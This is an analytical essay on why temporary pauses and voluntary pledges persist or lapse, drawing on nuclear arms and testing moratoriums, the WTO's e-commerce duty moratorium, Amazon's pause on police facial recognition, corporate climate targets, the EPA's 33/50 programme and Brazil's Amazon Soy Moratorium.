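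Both sides show signs of this thinking. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the 2021 extension of New START naive and argued that Russia could not be trusted. Gatilov treated American readiness to upload as evidence of what Washington wanted, although a cautious government would also stay ready if it feared that Russia might move first. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators in February that Russia could sprint ahead in an upload race if the United States began to expand its deployed force. Russia does not have the greater capacity on missiles in FAS's totals, so her warning depends on Russia being faster. If she is right, the United States has a self-interested reason not to expand its deployed force.

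Restraint did not decay quickly after verification stopped. For three years from February 2023, the two governments had no inspections and no official data, yet as far as American intelligence could tell, Russia stayed at or very near the treaty's limits. The Biden administration discussed a possible increase in June 2024 but did not order one in that year's nuclear strategy. The treaty was still legally in force during those years, which may have helped. Even so, planners who assumed the worst whenever inspections stopped would have increased their forces well before 2026.

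American pressure for more warheads also comes from concerns that inspections in Russia could not have resolved. DiNanno complained about Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never covered, and about the growth of China's arsenal. Biden's officials had likewise tied any increase to what adversaries in general were building. If the United States deploys more warheads in 2027 because of China, the loss of verification in Russia will be only part of the cause, and perhaps a small part.

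Another reply to FAS's argument is that satellites and cost still restrain both sides. This is persuasive for missiles and bombers. Satellites can count silos, submarines and aircraft, and new missiles are expensive. The estimated cost of Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, has risen from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, and the Air Force may have to keep the old missiles until 2050, according to The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon’s High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*. Keeping them running already costs over $2 billion a year. Russia is also short of money because of the war in Ukraine, as Podvig noted.

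The same reply is much weaker for warheads. Uploading puts warheads a country already owns on missiles it already owns, so it avoids most of the expense of a new missile, and satellites can detect it only indirectly. The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers could hold for years with no treaty and no inspectors, mainly because neither government could afford to go far beyond it or hide the attempt. The limit of 1,550 deployed warheads is less expensive to exceed and harder to monitor, and it appears to be the one that was restraining Russia.

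Lewis accepts this difference in his proposal after Shenzhen. He suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to stay at or below 700 deployed missiles and bombers for as long as the other two do. The pledge would not limit warheads, and it would require only a national list of the systems that count, not inspections. All three countries are already below 700, so none would have to dismantle anything. Lewis concedes that the pledge would not stop China from moving towards parity in warheads. Its value would be in discouraging later increases, which he thinks are hard to reverse once governments have planned them. The limit might constrain China first. Lewis estimates that China has about 492 deployed missiles and bombers, and would have about 642 if it loaded every launcher.

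## Temporary pauses that were extended or became indefinite

The SALT and New START limits began as treaty terms. Moratoriums usually begin as more modest commitments, often while a government negotiates or a company waits for a law. Some end on schedule, but others last for decades.

### How a pause can change the default

A pause may last because it changes the default, so that the people who want to resume an activity have to justify it. Suppose a town council closes the high street to cars for one summer. The councillors who want the closure must first persuade the rest. After three summers, cafés have put tables in the road and drivers have found other routes, so a councillor who wants the cars back has to make the case.

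This change could happen because people find substitutes for the activity and lose the staff and equipment they would need to resume it. Others may make plans that depend on the pause. Warnings that the pause would do harm may also become less persuasive each year that they don't come true.

The change isn't automatic, though. If the activity becomes more valuable, people give up more each year by continuing the pause, and opposition to it grows. The rules for renewal also matter. If the street reopens each September unless every councillor votes to keep it closed, one councillor can bring back the cars, even if the town has grown attached to its cafés.

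A pause has become the new default if it continues when the people in charge can't agree. If it ends instead, its supporters still have to win agreement for every extension. The table lists four pauses that differ in this respect.

| Pause | Original term | Extensions | Who could end it | Main cost of resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | One year | Two months, then no fixed term | Any of the three governments taking part | Blame for wrecking the test-ban talks |
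| American nuclear tests, 1992 | Nine months | Several, then indefinite | The president, with money from Congress | Long preparation, and tests by other countries |
| Duties on electronic transmissions, 1998 | Until the next ministerial conference | About every two years until 2026 | Any member that refused to renew | A new way of collecting duties, and disputes with trading partners |
| Police use of Amazon's facial recognition, 2020 | One year | Until further notice | Amazon | Bad publicity |

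### The nuclear-test pause of 1958

In August 1958 the United States offered to stop testing nuclear weapons for one year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) quoted the offer three months later. Eisenhower was prepared to extend the pause a year at a time as part of an agreement, but only if he determined each year that inspections were working and that wider arms control was making progress. Supporters of the pause would therefore have had to justify it every year.

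Time reported that the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons on 31 October, after a last-minute series of small explosions in Nevada. A week later, Eisenhower announced that the Soviet Union was still testing. He could have treated this as the end of his offer, but the United States continued its pause.

In the summer of 1959 Eisenhower extended the pause in nuclear testing by two months, to 31 December. The Geneva talks were in recess until October, and he was about to meet the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. According to Time, he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme. They objected mainly that the pause hindered research on compact weapons with less fallout.

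The public seemed to accept the pause more easily than the government did. Time found almost no public debate about it for a year, until Nelson Rockefeller, the governor of New York, called for tests to resume. Inside the government, two powerful agencies had technical reasons to resume testing, and a deadline gave them an occasion to argue for it.

The technical evidence also favoured them. In August 1958, Soviet and Western experts agreed on a system for monitoring tests. But according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, Secretary of State Christian Herter told a meeting in December 1959 that the experts had judged the system's ability to detect underground tests largely from a single explosion. That month the physicist Harold Brown advised the commission's chairman, in a telegram listed in the State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, that foolproof detection was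 impossible and that the United States should resume testing.

Eisenhower let the pause expire but did not resume testing. His *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, issued on 29 December, declared the United States free to test but promised to announce any resumption in advance. A draft by Bankhardt (1959) shows that by the next day an official was already preparing a reply to inquiries about how ready the country was to test.

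The United States didn't test for the next twenty months, though it had promised only to give notice before resuming. That promise may have helped a little, since anyone who wanted to resume had to persuade the president to say so publicly while the talks continued. The talks were probably a stronger reason not to test. Eisenhower had never presented the pause as valuable in itself, and when he proposed it in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he called a suspension significant if it led to more substantial agreements.

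The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, and the United States followed the same month. Both sides still had weapons laboratories and recent experience of testing, so they had little to rebuild. Any shift in American public opinion toward seeing not testing as the default had no counterpart in Moscow, where the leadership could decide in private and did not need to win over voters or a legislature.

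### The American pause since 1992

The United States conducted its last nuclear test, named Divider, underground in Nevada in September 1992, according to the Hoover Institution. The Arms Control Association's *ACA Responds to Trump’s Reckless Nuclear Testing Remarks* (2025) notes that Congress imposed a moratorium with support from both parties. The moratorium was to last nine months, but President Clinton extended it. In September 1996 he signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions.

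The CTBT cannot enter into force until the United States and eight other countries ratify it. Even so, the US signature changed the basis of the pause from a law with an end date to an open-ended political commitment, supported by a treaty that 188 states have signed. The original nine-month promise therefore doesn't fully explain what followed.

Other countries also stopped nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and since then North Korea is the only country known to have tested, most recently in 2017, according to CISAC's *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*.

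Before 1992, the American weapons laboratories could resolve doubts about a warhead by exploding one in a test. The Stockpile Stewardship Program gave them another way to do this, using specialised research facilities and subcritical experiments, in which chemical explosives shock plutonium or similar material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The heads of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command must also assess the weapons every year and consider whether a nuclear test would help resolve any problem.

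The programme removed the strongest technical argument for testing. In 1959 the weapons experts wanted tests because they had no good substitute. By 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had concluded that very small nuclear tests would add little for the United States compared with the programme's own tools. The Hoover Institution found no American official arguing that the country needed to resume testing for technical reasons.

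The pause has also influenced the design of new weapons. According to The Cipher Brief, the W93, a submarine missile warhead that the Navy intends to deploy by 2040, will use nuclear components based on designs already deployed or tested, so it won't need a nuclear test. Los Alamos National Laboratory has scheduled subcritical experiments into 2032. These are examples of embedding, because the plans, budgets and staff now depend on an alternative to nuclear explosions.

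Resuming explosive nuclear tests would be slow and expensive. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists thought that a test was probably not possible for 18 months and would need money from Congress, according to The War Zone's *Experts Explain How Reviving Nuclear Weapons Tests Would Actually Happen*. The Arms Control Association estimated that a contained underground test would take at least 36 months. Another obstacle is that the tall buildings of Las Vegas, including the Trump Hotel, are not designed for strong shaking, according to a warning quoted by Michigan Public (2025).

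The greatest drawback of resuming American nuclear tests may be what other countries would learn by testing in response. The United States has conducted 1,030 nuclear tests, Russia and the Soviet Union 715, and China only 45. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists agreed other countries would follow an American test, and that this would give them a chance to catch up. A worldwide pause preserves the American lead, so the United States may give up very little by not testing.

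That weakens the case for persistence. If the United States would have stopped testing anyway once it had enough data, the 1992 law changed only when it stopped. But the complaint about compact weapons in 1959 shows that weapons designers can usually find something else to test, and the stewardship programme was a response to the pause. Without the pause, the laboratories would probably still be asking for nuclear tests from time to time.

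### The testing order of October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing. Days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for the warheads, said the order did not mean nuclear explosions. He spoke of "noncritical explosions" that test the other parts of a weapon, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42*. The laboratories were already doing such experiments.

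In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno of the State Department accused China of having conducted several tests that produced a nuclear yield, including one on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw put the yield of the alleged 2020 test at ten tons of TNT, or more if China had muffled the blast. The organisation that monitors the test ban had recorded two very small seismic events that day, but its head, Robert Floyd, said they were too weak for its data alone to establish the cause. China called the accusation unfounded.

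According to Reuters' *State Dept* (2026), DiNanno told senators in March that not testing put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", but said there was no decision on what a testing programme would look like. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. NNSA (2026) described the experiment as non-nuclear and intended to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions. Singh's *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026) explained that it focused on muffled blasts of the kind Washington attributes to China.

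More than a year after an order that was to take effect "immediately", the United States had announced no nuclear explosion. This is what we would expect if not testing had become the default. The president wanted to resume some kind of testing, but his officials disagreed about what he meant, and the pause continued while they worked it out. The reason he gave also fits this, since he claimed only that others had broken the pause first, not that the weapons needed testing.

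The administration still has two years to prepare a test, and the pause depends on what other nuclear powers do. In November 2025 Putin asked his government for proposals on resuming Russian tests and promised to respond in kind to any American test, CBS News reported. A year later Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy to international organisations in Vienna, urged nuclear states to strictly observe their voluntary moratoria. But he thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests, according to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026).

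Monitoring has continued despite these disputes, unlike New START's inspections. Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023, but it still operates 32 of the monitoring network's planned 337 stations and laboratories and sends their data to Vienna, Floyd told Kommersant. More than 90 percent of the network is ready. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty enters into force, so accusations about very small explosions are difficult to settle. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball argues that nuclear states should agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites in the meantime.

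### Duties on electronic transmissions, 1998–2026

In May 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which sets rules for international trade, declared that they would "continue their current practice" of not charging customs duties on electronic transmissions. The moratorium applies to goods and services delivered over the internet, such as software, e-books, films and video games. In *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy*, Jose (2026) explains that it was a political commitment, which members could not enforce through the WTO's dispute procedure. Members also had to renew it periodically, normally at the ministerial conferences held about every two years.

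Renewal required consensus, so any member could block it. The moratorium lapsed after the 1999 Seattle conference and again after the 2003 Cancún conference, because both collapsed over other matters. Members restored it in 2001 and 2004. The World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026) wrongly describes the 2026 expiry as the first.

Nobody imposed duties during those gaps, the first of which lasted about two years. Members may have been confident of renewal, since they weren't arguing about the moratorium itself. They would also have had trouble collecting duties, because a downloaded film, unlike a crate of discs, doesn't pass through a port where customs officers can stop it. Jose thinks that the moratorium deterred members somewhat but that these practical difficulties probably mattered more.

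The moratorium became more contentious as digital trade grew. In 1998 it cost members almost nothing. Malay Mail's *What the WTO e‑commerce moratorium is* (2026) cites a United Nations research paper which estimated that developing countries could have lost $10 billion in tariff revenue in 2017. It also cites a study by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which found that taxes on imported digital services could largely make up the loss. In 2022 India, Indonesia, South Africa and others threatened to block renewal. The members agreed to extend the moratorium but gave it an expiry date for the first time. In 2024 they moved the expiry to the next ministerial conference or 31 March 2026, whichever came first.

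That conference met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. It made no decision on the moratorium, which therefore expired under the 2024 decision. The United States had wanted to make the moratorium permanent but was willing to accept an extension to the end of 2030. Brazil and Turkey insisted on a two-year extension. Even India and South Africa had stopped insisting that it expire on schedule.

The main parties all preferred some extension of the moratorium to none, but they couldn't agree on how long it should be, so they got no extension. After 28 years, the moratorium's supporters still needed consensus to extend it. If the rules had instead required consensus to end it, the same disagreement would have kept it in force.

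Accounts differ on who was responsible. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an agreement among 164 members. Delegates from Africa, Asia and South America who spoke to Third World Network mostly blamed Washington's negotiating strategy and its emphasis on a permanent ban. Both accounts can be true under a consensus rule, because either side could have saved the moratorium by accepting the other's date.

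Many members have since tried to rebuild the commitment in smaller groups. During the conference, 67 of them announced interim arrangements for an agreement on electronic commerce that permanently bans duties among its parties. On 7 May the United States and 18 other members promised, for an unspecified period, not to charge one another duties, according to *WTO members agree e-commerce duty pact after moratorium lapses* in The Nation (Thailand). The group soon grew to 23. Turkey dropped its objection to a temporary extension for the whole organisation, but Brazil still opposed a four-year extension.

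The dispute has since spread to the moratorium's replacement, an agreement among 67 WTO members. Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reports that in October the United States criticised the WTO's director-general for accepting formal custody of the agreement, and the European Union defended her. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the meeting ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium.

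As of July 2026, Jose knew of no member that had imposed duties. That is weak evidence that the old promise still has influence, because collecting duties was already difficult and would take time to organise. The new pacts are better evidence, because their members promised again before anyone had imposed a duty, and they are very unlikely to have chosen this particular rule without the moratorium to copy.

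### Amazon's moratorium on police facial recognition

On 10 June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year ban on police use of the facial recognition technology in Rekognition, its image and video analysis service. Besides this time limit, the moratorium had a purpose that resembled an end condition, since Amazon hoped the year would give Congress time to pass rules on facial recognition. Organisations such as Thorn could keep using the software to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children.

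Congress didn't pass such rules within the year. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021). Police use could originally have resumed after a year unless Amazon acted, but now it could resume only if Amazon acted. Amazon could make this change without the agreement of other companies or governments.

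Amazon gave no reason for the extension. Announcing that police sales would resume would probably have revived the criticism of 2020, while the extension attracted little attention. Resuming sales would have taken almost no technical work, because Amazon continued to sell the same feature to other customers. The main reason for the extension was therefore probably public opinion, along with any objections from Amazon's own staff.

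In January 2024 the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in the US Department of Justice's published list of artificial intelligence projects. The FBI was using it in Project Tyr to search images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information. The entry did not mention facial recognition, and the FBI declined to comment.

Amazon replied that it was "false" to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium*. It said the moratorium applied to police departments' use of the face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and pointed out that Rekognition has many functions that do not involve faces. That is a reasonable answer about Project Tyr as the department described it. But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the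 FBI, and Amazon did not answer that question in the published reply.

On 10 June, Amazon had announced a moratorium on "police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology", without limiting it to criminal investigations. Computer Weekly checked archived copies of Amazon's terms of service and found that this limit first appeared on 26 June. The terms also let the police use face comparison to find missing people. In early 2024 Amazon said the narrower moratorium was still in force, and it does not seem to have announced an end to it since.

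### When the scope narrows

A company can narrow a pause until it prevents much less, yet still call it a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police forces would run 1,000 face searches a year without a moratorium, 900 in criminal investigations and 100 for missing people. A full moratorium would prevent all 1,000, and one limited to criminal investigations would prevent 900. A moratorium that exempted criminal investigations would prevent only 100, but the company could still say it had a moratorium on police use.

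By this measure, Amazon's pause has persisted in part. The exemption for missing people probably allowed a small share of the searches that worried critics, and the pause still covered criminal investigations. The uncertainty about federal agencies could matter more, because the FBI is a large potential customer for the use the moratorium was meant to stop.

The WTO moratorium had a similar weakness from the beginning, because members never agreed on what "electronic transmissions" meant. Indonesia, the only member to create a tariff category for some intangible goods, maintains that the ban covers the signal and not the film or software it carries. On that reading, a government could tax almost everything of value. The 2026 pacts cover both the signal and its contents, so their commitment is broader than the old one, but it applies to far fewer countries.

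The moratoria on nuclear testing don't share a definition of a test. The United States observes a zero-yield standard, which rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction. Russia and China say they are observing moratoria but don't define a test, and the United States has for years accused Russia of failing to meet the American standard. The Hoover Institution estimates that the smallest tests above zero yield could release energy equal to perhaps two kilograms of TNT, which a distant seismic station would be very unlikely to detect.

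Such tests could help Russia or China maintain their weapons, but the National Research Council judged them unlikely to let Russia develop new strategic capabilities. Even tests of up to a hundred tons would probably not be enough to develop new types of strategic weapon outside a country's past testing experience. Even if the accusations are true, the moratoria have prevented the large explosions that mattered most to weapons development before the 1990s. But if the United States conducted a ten-ton test in response to the one Washington alleges, it would openly break the zero-yield standard, and Putin has already promised to respond if that happens.

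## Company pledges after the target date

Amazon's announcement of a pause on police facial recognition drew far more attention than the extension a year later. If public interest in a pledge fades that quickly, the company's reason for keeping it matters. One possible reason is reputation, since customers, investors or journalists might object if the company stopped, but only if they noticed. The other is embedding, which can keep a company to its pledge even after outsiders have forgotten it.

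Suppose a furniture maker promised to stop using a toxic glue by 2020, and returning to it in 2021 would save $100,000 a year. If the company would lose $2 million in sales when customers found out, fear for its reputation will deter it only if the chance of discovery in a given year is above 5 percent (100,000 / 2,000,000). If it also rebuilt its production line for the new glue, and converting the line back would cost $1.5 million, the savings would take fifteen years to cover that expense. The company would then probably stay with the new glue even if there were no chance of discovery.

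### What happens when a climate target falls due

*Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84 percent of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, disclosed a climate target in 2025. Because these targets apply to a particular date, a company that meets its target can usually let emissions rise again the next year without breaking its pledge.

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined emissions targets that fell due in 2020. It used data from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental reports from companies, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's emissions, either from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The sample included 1,041 companies, whose direct emissions made up about 5 percent of the world total.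 The average target was a cut of about 24 percent.

Jiang and colleagues counted a target as achieved if the company reported reaching it, and as failed if the company still reported on it in 2021 but had fallen short. They counted an unmet target as disappeared if the company had stopped mentioning it before then. They left out companies that had stopped reporting to CDP altogether.

| | Achieved | Failed | Disappeared |
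|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (60.8%) | 88 (8.5%) | 320 (30.7%) |
| Issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Had media coverage of the outcome | 48 | 3 | 0 |

For every company that reported missing its target, more than three stopped mentioning theirs. Many of these were probably going to miss them too. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of these companies from their own emissions figures, and 63 percent of those would have missed their targets. Only 15 percent of the disappearances happened in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain them.

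Other companies replaced the old target with a more ambitious one for a later year. Finnair, Finland's national airline, did not mention its 2020 target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. A new target may well reflect greater ambition, but it also delays when anyone can check the result.

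Companies faced very few consequences for missing their targets. Jiang and colleagues found no significant unusual movements in share prices or trading around the release of the CDP data, the companies' own sustainability reports or any press coverage. They also compared companies that missed their targets with those that met them, before and after the results came out. Missing a target made no significant difference to the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of media coverage or the companies' environmental ratings. The one exception was that companies which missed easy targets got lower scores from one rating agency, MSCI.

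When companies announced the targets, their media coverage became more favourable and their environmental ratings rose, although their share prices did not respond. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and expect little penalty for missing it. Jiang and colleagues checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or had excused failures because of the pandemic or because the targets were hard. None of these explanations accounted for the lack of a penalty.

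The press reported three of the failures, those of FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. In the days around the articles, shares fell by about 5.8 percent at Kraft Heinz and 4.2 percent at FedEx, after allowing for market movements. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the following year. If exposure costs 5 percent of a company's value and 3 failures in 88 come to light, the expected cost of a failure that a company discloses is 0.034 × 5, or about 0.17 percent. This is very rough, since other news may have moved either share price. No company in the sample that kept quiet was exposed, so the estimated chance of exposure for such a company is zero.

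All three companies had admitted in their own reports that they had missed their targets, and journalists repeated those admissions. Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may therefore punish the most honest companies. Of the companies that had missed their targets and whose sustainability reports they could find, only a third acknowledged the failure, and some of those avoided words such as "missed".

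Disclosure laws don't seem to have solved the problem. Companies in countries with mandatory environmental reporting met their targets less often, mainly because more of the targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that greater pressure makes silence more attractive than open failure, but they acknowledge that companies elsewhere may overstate their success. Failures and disappearances were both less common in countries with a freer press, which is consistent with the idea that concern for reputation influences companies when others are watching.

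If reputation does so little to enforce a target on its due date, it should do even less afterwards. When a company meets its 2020 target and then lets emissions climb in 2022, reporters have no target number or year to check against, as they would if the company had missed its target.

Yet the companies whose targets disappeared had cut their emissions by about as much as those that met theirs, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fear of exposure is a poor explanation for those cuts, because no newspaper covered the targets' disappearance. The companies may have been working towards a newer target, or cutting emissions for other reasons, such as energy costs. The figures stop at the due date, so they can't show whether the cuts lasted.

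### The 33/50 programme after 1995

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started the 33/50 programme in 1991 and asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for declining to join or for missing the goals. The agency closed the programme in 1995 and declared it a success.

After 1995 companies could no longer take credit for being in the programme, which removed much of the reputational reward. Some pressure remained, because American factories still had to report their toxic releases to the government, and newspapers and neighbours could look up the figures. But nobody was asking whether companies still kept to a goal whose date had passed.

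In *Voluntary pollution reduction programs, environmental management, and environmental performance*, Sam, Khanna and Innes (2009) used data from 1989 to 1998 to study how the 33/50 programme worked. They focused on total quality environmental management, a system in which companies treat pollution as a product defect and keep redesigning products and processes to create less waste. They found that joining 33/50 led companies to adopt the system, which in turn reduced releases of the programme's chemicals. Participation also reduced releases beyond the system's effect, both during the programme and after it.

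These results fit embedding well. A company that has trained its engineers to look for waste and changed how it buys materials doesn't usually reverse those changes when a government programme closes. The engineers keep looking, and they may find savings unrelated to the original 17 chemicals. But the data cover only three years after the programme, and a routine can last that long through inertia.

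Records for about 12,000 plants run much further, to 2013, and support only part of this account. During the programme, participating plants did more than other plants to prevent pollution at the source, for example by changing a process, and to recycle, recover or treat the waste they still produced. After 1995 they stayed ahead only in dealing with waste they had already produced, and they shifted from recycling and recovering it towards treating it.

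This fits poorly with the theory about management systems, because total quality environmental management is supposed to prevent waste at the source. If the programme had permanently changed how companies thought about pollution, participants should have kept finding more ways to prevent it. Treatment equipment is a simpler way for a change to become embedded, because a plant that has a filter and somebody to run it tends to keep using and replacing the filter.

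But the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Sam and colleagues measured releases, while the plant records show how often plants adopted new prevention measures. A factory that replaced a solvent in 1993 can't replace it again in 1999, yet its releases stay lower every year. Participants may have fallen back to the ordinary rate of new measures because they had already taken the obvious ones. If so, the old cuts persisted but the programme's influence on further improvement weakened.

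*Do Voluntary Pollution Reduction Programs (VPRs) Spur Innovation in Environmental Technology* describes two ways the programme could have affected research. Companies that have promised to reduce pollution by more than the law requires have a reason to invent cheaper ways of doing it. But they may instead move money from research to monitoring and quick fixes, which reduce emissions now but leave them with fewer new technologies later. In a later version of this work, *Do voluntary pollution reduction programs (VPRs) spur or deter environmental innovation?*, Carrion-Flores, Innes and Sam (2013) tested the programme's effect using environmental patents in 127 American manufacturing industries from 1989 to 2004. The test needs a long period because research that a company cancels in 1994 may not show up as a missing patent for several years. If a company cuts research to meet its pledge, its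 emissions can stay lower after the target date even though it is less able to reduce them further.

The selection problem arises here too. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) asked whether a scheme with no specific reward or penalty might be credited with reductions that companies were going to make anyway. The plant records don't rule this out. Participants also did more about chemicals that were not on the programme's list, which could mean that good habits spread through the plant or, equally, that the companies that joined already cared more about pollution.

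Companies' motives for joining also matter, because some motives end with the programme. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found evidence that regulators rewarded participants with lighter scrutiny and that companies joined partly in the hope of this. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs* (2014) mentions other possible motives, including cutting costs, improving a company's image with green customers and investors, preventing regulation, and hiding poor performance. A company that found a cheaper process would keep it after 1995, while one that joined to please an inspector or delay a law would have had much less reason to continue.

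The evidence makes it fairly likely that some of the programme's effect outlasted it. Embedding explains this better than reputation does, since the equipment seems to have lasted longer than enthusiasm for the programme.

### Factory repairs and inspections in Bangladesh

Factory repairs can also remain after the scheme that paid for them ends, though safe conduct may not continue. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Western clothing companies responded with two schemes to have their suppliers' factories inspected and repaired. One group signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety, a legally binding agreement that allowed the trade unions that signed it to take a company to arbitration. The other group, mostly North American companies, set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which they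 ran themselves without unions as parties.

Factories in both schemes completed most of the repairs inspectors ordered. The Alliance closed in 2018, and some of its members created a smaller voluntary organisation to continue monitoring. The Accord's members signed a successor agreement instead. In 2020 the Accord's inspection work passed to a Bangladeshi council of clothing brands, factory owners and unions, and a further binding agreement followed in 2021.

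Structural repairs such as strengthened columns last after inspections end, but everyday safety practices such as keeping fire exits unlocked depend on repeated checks. The closure of the Alliance therefore put its repairs at much less risk than its safety practices. The Accord was better placed to continue the checks because unions were parties to it and could press for renewal when its term ended. Its legal force probably helped, though the companies that accepted a binding agreement may also have been more committed already.

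### The Amazon Soy Moratorium, 2006–2016

The Amazon Soy Moratorium began in 2006 as a two-year pledge by soy traders not to buy or finance soy from newly cleared rainforest. The traders agreed to it after Greenpeace campaigned against such soy and large customers such as McDonald's put pressure on them. In its later form, the pact applied to any Amazon land cleared after July 2008, even if the clearing was legal.

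*The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) describes how a series of short renewals kept the pledge going until 2016. All the parties then agreed to continue it with no fixed end date, until Brazil's wider controls on deforestation were good enough, which was a vague condition.

The pact was easier to keep than its critics often suggested. Farmers already had between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of land cleared before the 2008 cutoff, where they could plant soy without losing access to the main buyers. The area under soy in the Amazon more than tripled. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the areas the pact covered.

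The traders could also share the burden of keeping their pledge. Together they bought about 90 percent of the Amazon's soy, and they used a single system to monitor individual farms. If only one trader had refused soy from newly cleared land, the farmer could have sold it to a competitor, and the trader would have lost business without saving any forest. When almost every buyer refused this soy, newly cleared land became less valuable.

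The evidence that the pact reduced deforestation is reasonably good. When it began, nearly a third of soy expansion in the Amazon came directly from clearing forest. From 2008 to 2024, farmers added about 6 million hectares of soy, and only 4 percent of that expansion came directly from clearing forest. This share stayed low even under President Jair Bolsonaro, who governed from 2019 to 2022, although Veja's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* reports that overall deforestation rose by about 60 percent in those years. If the law alone had been protecting forest from soy, soy farmers should have cleared more of it when enforcement weakened.

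Rausch and colleagues cite an estimate, meant to isolate the pact's own effect, that it reduced deforestation by 35 percent, or 1.8 million hectares, in areas at risk from soy expansion over the first ten years. A larger figure often appears in the public debate. Deforestation fell by 69 percent between 2009 and 2022 in the municipalities that the pact monitored, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*, but that fall also reflects other causes, including government enforcement.

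Some of that clearing may have moved elsewhere, for example to the Cerrado, the savanna next to the Amazon. Rausch and colleagues acknowledge this but still consider the pact the most effective voluntary supply-chain policy ever adopted. The team is not neutral, since Reis works for the conservation group WWF-Brazil and another co-author works for Greenpeace, and both organisations helped run the pact and defended it in court. WWF-Switzerland also paid for part of the research, and two of the team worked on the earlier estimate. They published their data and code, so others can check the results.

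### How the soy pact lost its members

The traders' coordination made the pact effective but also exposed it to competition law. Soy producers, the national farm confederation and committees of Congress complained to CADE, Brazil's competition authority, that the traders were running a collective boycott. The law firm Lefosse's *Soy Moratorium* (2026) explains that they objected to competing buyers jointly imposing conditions stricter than Brazil's Forest Code. The code requires farmers in the Amazon to preserve 80 percent of their land but lets them clear the rest, according to the Associated Press' *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026).

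In August 2025 CADE's investigative branch opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies. It ordered them to suspend the pact or pay 250,000 reais a day. A federal court blocked the order within days, and in November Justice Flávio Dino of the Supreme Court froze all the cases until that court could rule. The pact's main members were still in it at the end of the year.

Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy-producing state, had meanwhile found a more effective form of pressure in a 2024 law that removed tax benefits from companies that joined agreements restricting the expansion of farming. The law left the pact legal but made membership expensive. Before it took effect, Reuters' *Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil* reported that some of the largest traders were preparing to leave the pact to keep the benefits, citing two people with direct knowledge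 of the matter.

The law came into force on 1 January 2026. Four days later Abiove, the association that represents Cargill, Bunge, ADM and other traders, announced that it was withdrawing, according to Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026). Abiove said that individual companies could stay if they gave up the tax benefits. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) found that by July the pact's website no longer listed any companies.

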